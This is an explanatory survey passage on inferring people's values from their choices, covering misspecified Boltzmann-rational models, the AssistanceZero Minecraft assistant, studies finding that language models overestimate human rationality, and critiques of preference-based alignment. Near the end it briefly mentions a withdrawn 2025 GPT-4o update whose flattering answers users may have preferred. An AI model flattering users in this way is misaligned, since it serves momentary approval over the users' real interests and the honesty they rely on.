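*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a walker on a frozen lake, a grid of 25 squares with ice, holes and two rewards. In one example, the walker plans only a few steps ahead. The larger reward lies beyond that range, so the walker takes the smaller one nearby. An observer who models the walker as Boltzmann-rational assumes that it considered both, and infers that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one.

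Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The distant reward is worth 4 and the nearby one 1. The observer doesn't know this, and thinks it equally likely that the values are the other way round. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

P(walker goes to the nearby reward, if it is worth 1) = exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(4)) = 5%

P(walker goes to the nearby reward, if it is worth 4) = exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1)) = 95%

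After one walk, the observer is 95% sure that the walker values the nearby reward more. After three walks, it is 99.99% sure. An observer who knew that the walker couldn't see the distant reward would expect the same walk whichever reward the walker valued more, so its belief would stay at 50/50.

Letting the observer estimate β doesn't help. The walker makes the same choice every time, and the best fit under the formula is someone who reliably picks the better reward.

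The false confidence also makes an assistant less likely to ask. The observer's belief has an entropy of 1 bit at 50/50 and almost none after three walks. An assistant that weighs the value of a question, as REVOIR does, would therefore calculate that asking has almost no value, although one question would correct the mistake.

### Comparing the correct model with the usual one

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality. They started from the Bellman equation, which a rational planner uses to work out how good it is to be in a given situation:

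value now = best, over all actions, of the average of (reward + γ × value of the next situation)

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much a planner cares about later rewards. Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. A lower γ makes the planner short-sighted, false probabilities make it too optimistic or too sure of its control over events, and a distorted reward makes it weigh losses more heavily than gains. Choosing actions by the Boltzmann formula, instead of always choosing the best one, adds random error.

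The people in these tests were all simulated. Researchers can't assign a bias to a real person, and they can't check an inference about what a real person values because they have no independent record of that person's values.

The researchers scored each observer by its log loss, which is −log of the probability it gives to the person's true values. A lower loss is better. In the example above, an observer that ignores the walk and keeps its 50/50 belief has a loss of 0.69. The Boltzmann-rational observer has a loss of 3.05 after one walk and 9.0 after three.

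In both small random problems and a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the bias itself did when the observer modelled it correctly. In some cases, the observer would have done better to keep its starting belief.

An approximate model of the bias was often enough, though. In many cases, observers who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did observers who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

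The study also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. In the driving simulation, a driver had to merge near two other cars and had one of four possible preferences, so the observer started with 2 bits of uncertainty. Watching a driver that planned seven steps ahead removed less than 0.01 bits, because it merged between the two cars whatever it preferred. Watching one that planned only three steps ahead removed 1 bit, because it left the road to overtake if it cared a lot about speed and merged otherwise.

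Random error can be informative. A perfectly rational traveller always takes the better of two flights, however small the difference, but a Boltzmann-rational traveller takes it more often when the difference is larger. Repeated choices therefore reveal how strongly the traveller prefers that flight.

An assistant benefits from this only if it knows which bias a person has. Each simulated person had a single bias, but real people have several at once, including some that nobody has described.

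### How much a small error in the model matters

No model of people will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in a model by its divergence from the person's real behaviour:

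D = average of log(true probability of a choice / probability the model gives it)

The average is over the choices the person makes, and D is zero for a perfect model.

The discouraging result concerns actions on a continuous scale. Suppose a person sets a slider between 0 and 1, and an unknown number θ represents which end they prefer. The observer sees one setting, at 1, and concludes that θ is close to 1. But the person actually prefers low settings, except that they wildly overvalue a tiny range of settings next to the one the observer saw. If that range is narrow enough, the person's behaviour matches the model's almost everywhere, so D is tiny even though the observer's estimate of θ is at the wrong end of the scale.

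Hong and colleagues prove that someone like this exists for any set of observed actions, any assumed model and any limit on D, however small. The squared error in the inferred values is then more than half its maximum possible value. But such a person is very unlikely, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions the observer saw.

The encouraging result adds a condition that rules out such quirks. With unlimited data, the result follows in three steps. Let θ\* be the person's true value, θ̃ the observer's estimate, and loss(θ) the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the person's choices if the value is θ.

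1. The observer picks the θ̃ with the lowest loss. If the loss curve bends upwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, then loss(θ\*) − loss(θ̃) is at least (c/2) × (θ̃ − θ\*)².
2. No model can have a lower loss than the person's true probabilities have, and the assumed model's loss at θ\* is higher than that minimum by exactly D. So loss(θ\*) − loss(θ̃) is at most D.
3. Therefore (θ̃ − θ\*)² ≤ 2D / c.

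The squared error grows at most in proportion to D. Cutting D to a quarter halves the largest possible error in θ.

Suppose a traveller is choosing between two flights, and θ, the difference in their value, lies between −3 and 3. For the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, c is about 0.045. If the true difference is 1, the formula predicts that the traveller picks the better flight 73% of the time. If a slight habit lowers the actual rate to 70%, D is 0.0024, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.33. The observer would estimate the difference as 0.85, an error of 0.15.

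The short-sighted walker always takes the nearby reward, even though the distant one is worth 3 more and the formula gives the nearby one only a 5% chance of being chosen. D is 3.05, and the bound allows an error of up to 11.6 on a scale 6 wide, so it is uninformative here. The two papers are therefore compatible, because the biases that did so much harm in Chan and colleagues' study can be large errors in the model.

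The condition in the first step can also fail for ordinary behaviour. It requires that once an increase in θ makes an action less attractive, further increases never make it attractive again. This is true of someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream as chocolate gets better, but not of a small navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe, where going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6.

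Hong and colleagues also bound D itself for particular biases, but those bounds are too loose to use in practice. Their test grid has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a walker with a discount factor of 0.90, the formula gives an upper bound of 1,200 on D, but a D of 3.05 was already enough to make the guarantee useless.

Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the bounds. In three grids and a lunar landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. The error in the inferred values grew as each bias grew, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in those values.

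They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the landing pad's position from such flights. It did better the more its model of the player behaved like the imitation and the less like a near-perfect pilot.

This is weaker support than it sounds. The researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the behaviour it was supposed to predict, which guarantees improvement in the right direction in a way that guessing at a bias does not. The observer also had to infer only one number.

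### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate instead ask which kinds of false assumption leave the conclusions intact, however large the error in the model.

The Boltzmann-rational model can work even if the assumed β is wrong. Suppose three flights are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a traveller whose β is 3. An observer who assumes a β of 1 will infer values of 9, 6 and 3, plus or minus a constant. These values are wrong, but the order of the flights and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are right, so an assistant would book the same flight.

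Skalse and Abate also show that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the best actions if, in every situation, the person chooses the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula. The short-sighted walker and the traveller in the first section who always clicks the top result both break the first condition.

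The standard models can't reliably infer a person's preferences if they use the wrong discount factor or make wrong assumptions about what the person expects their actions to do. Both errors are common in practice. A user who thinks a cheap ticket is refundable will buy it, and an assistant that knows it isn't may conclude that the user doesn't care about refunds.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred values. This is more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues' conclusion, mainly because the two teams make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every set of values a person could have, while Hong and colleagues use their condition on the loss curve to exclude cases where small errors in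 the model have large effects. Neither paper shows how often such cases occur with real users.

### A building assistant that plans without knowing the goal

These results all concern an observer who only watches and draws conclusions, but an assistant also acts, and the person reacts to what it does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the assistant's model of the person matters when the two interact this way, using an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees the plan of a house, and the two can't talk, so the assistant must infer the plan from the person's moves.

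The building area has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so it is impossible to work through a list of every possible goal, as CLIPS, the helper described earlier, did.

AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the house, and combines it with the kind of search that AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, uses to play chess and Go. To choose a move, it does the following:

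1. From all the moves so far, the network estimates the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
2. The search tries out a move for the assistant and uses the network to predict the person's next move.
3. It scores the moves by averaging over the possible houses. A correct change earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.
4. It repeats this for many sequences of moves, then favours the move that did best.

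Placing a block loses points on average when the network assigns less than a 50% probability to its being correct, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the person's moves reveal more. The assistant can do some work with very little information, such as digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline.

The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that learns to act without a separate prediction of the goal. Early in training, its clearest feedback was that most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. With the same simulated person, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the advantage came from what the network had learned with the search's help.

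### Which model of the builder was most useful

An assistant like this needs a simulated person to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating one. Two learned to build in whatever way earned the most reward. One of these used PPO with some added randomness, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational, and the other used AlphaZero. Three learned by imitating recordings of five real people. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning by searching for good moves while staying close to what a person would do.

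The table shows the two reward-based models, the best model of each other kind, and real people building alone. The first column is the average negative log probability the model gave to a real person's next move, so lower is better.

| | Error in predicting people | House complete after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
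| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

There are over 20,000 possible actions, although only some are allowed at any moment. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that gave all 20,000 actions the same probability would score 9.9. The roughly Boltzmann-rational model did worse than that, so, as with the short-sighted walker, using a confident but false model was worse than using no model.

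Pure imitation predicted single moves best, but its small mistakes added up, and it built much more slowly than people do. Adding planning corrected this and made the predictions only slightly less accurate.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated people and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the poor results to the assumption that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational. But the reward-based models also built far too fast, finishing nearly the whole house in five minutes, so an assistant trained with them may have learned mainly that there was little left to do. Training an assistant with a Boltzmann-rational model slowed to human speed would distinguish between the two explanations.

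### Results with real people

Sixteen people then built a house with AssistanceZero, the assistant trained on the best piKL model. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan, and with an assistant trained by imitation. The imitation assistant learned first from simulated building and then from recordings of the experienced player, much as developers train a chatbot on example answers.

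On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It had inferred from the broken block that the person wanted a different house, though nobody had programmed it to interpret broken blocks that way.

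The study shows that an assistant can help real people when it tracks its uncertainty about the goal and practises with a realistic model of a person. It doesn't show how much the realistic model contributed, because no real person tried an assistant that had practised with a Boltzmann-rational builder. The comparison with ordinary training methods is also incomplete, because the researchers didn't test an assistant trained by RLHF. That training would require raters to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

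Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages in place of building moves. A language model would play the user, and at the end of the conversation a second one would judge whether the user's task was complete. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask clarifying questions. But the plan depends on how well language models imitate the way people choose.

### How rational language models expect people to be

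Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared people's answers to 9,831 choices between gambles with five language models' predictions of those answers. A typical problem offers \$5 for certain or a 50% chance of \$10. A perfectly rational player, in the simple sense used here, always takes the gamble with the higher expected value.

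The table shows how closely the models' predictions followed that rule, and how closely they followed people's real choices, when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Correlation with the rational choice | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
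| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

The strongest models predicted that people would follow the rule almost perfectly. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisy and matched neither people nor the rule well, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

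The format of the predictions slightly exaggerates the gap. Each prediction made with reasoning was a single choice, like the rational answer, while the figure for people is based on the share who chose each gamble. When the models predicted shares too, their correlations with the rational answer were only slightly lower.

In a second experiment, the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, which is closer to what an assistant does. They compared 47 decisions about sweets or electric shocks and judged which ones gave stronger evidence that someone liked a particular item. For instance, choosing one sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at about 0.95 with a rational observer's.

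People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so an assistant can interpret someone's choices just as a human observer would and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish between matching what people expect of each other and matching what people do. Judging an assistant's inferences by whether they seem sensible tests only whether they match people's expectations.

These models date from 2024, and later evidence comes from a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) explains that the game measures how many steps ahead players think. If the fraction is two thirds and everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is 22, and so on down to 0. Real players stop after a few steps, so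 picking 0 usually loses.

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models overestimated how logically their human opponents would play, whether those opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart". The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. But *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found that models in the same kind of game reasoned at most one step ahead, less than people do. Those models played against each other, so the difference may come from their assumptions about their opponents.

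Other recent studies examine models' own choices, which matter when a model simulates a user. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models with reasoning switched on maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium version of the same product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the request described a treat or an upgrade as when it described a routine purchase.

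People shift in the same direction, but according to the theory Sun and colleagues were testing, this is because a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the models more sensitive to the wording. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, so this comparison depends on the theory being right about people.

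A simulated shopper could react to a sales pitch much as a person would but react differently from a person to a price change. Making models uniformly less rational wouldn't correct this. People's degree of rationality also varies. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), people chose much more like a rational player when the odds were implicit than when they were spelled out.

### Whether preferences are the right target

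Everything so far in this section assumes that a person has a set of preferences and that the assistant's task is to find them. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

One of their objections is that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose two users prefer the Friday flight to the Saturday one. One wants a longer weekend, and the other has promised to be at a friend's birthday dinner on Friday night. If the Friday flight is delayed until midnight, the first may still want it, while the second no longer has a reason to take it and may want to phone the friend. An assistant that has learned only the ranking can't tell what to do next.

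A person's values may not all fit on one scale. Someone may be unable to say how much money would make up for missing a dinner, and may think the question is misguided. A model that gives each option a score has to assume an exchange rate between the two, and it will treat the person's hesitation as random error.

A third objection is that the theory of rational choice doesn't distinguish preferences an assistant should serve from those it shouldn't. Consistent preferences can be malicious, or the product of manipulation. The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a mild example, since users may well have preferred its flattering answers.

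Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an assistant should follow standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people affected. Besides trying to satisfy a client, for example, a good travel agent mentions that a ticket is nonrefundable, declines to help with a false insurance claim, and doesn't exploit the client's habit of clicking on the first result. The published guidelines for ChatGPT and Claude already contain standards of this kind, although the companies decide what goes into them.

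Defenders of preference models can reply that imperfect models can still be useful and can improve. Hong and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect smaller errors from better models where its condition holds, and the piKL builder shows that a modest amount of human data can make a model much more realistic. A model can also include reasons. If it represents the birthday dinner as part of the user's situation, it can predict that the flight's value depends on its arrival time.

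An assistant that has standards for its role still has to infer what the user wants. If it is told to act as a good travel agent would, for example, it still has to work out which Friday the user means. A false model of how people choose will still distort its beliefs about the user's intent.

But this reply works only for people whose values are settled. The bound on the distance between the inferred value θ̃ and the true value θ\* assumes that θ\* exists. When a user hasn't yet decided, or can't weigh two values against each other, there is no θ\* to infer, and a more accurate model of their choices won't produce one. For these users, the assistant needs a standard for helping them make up their minds.
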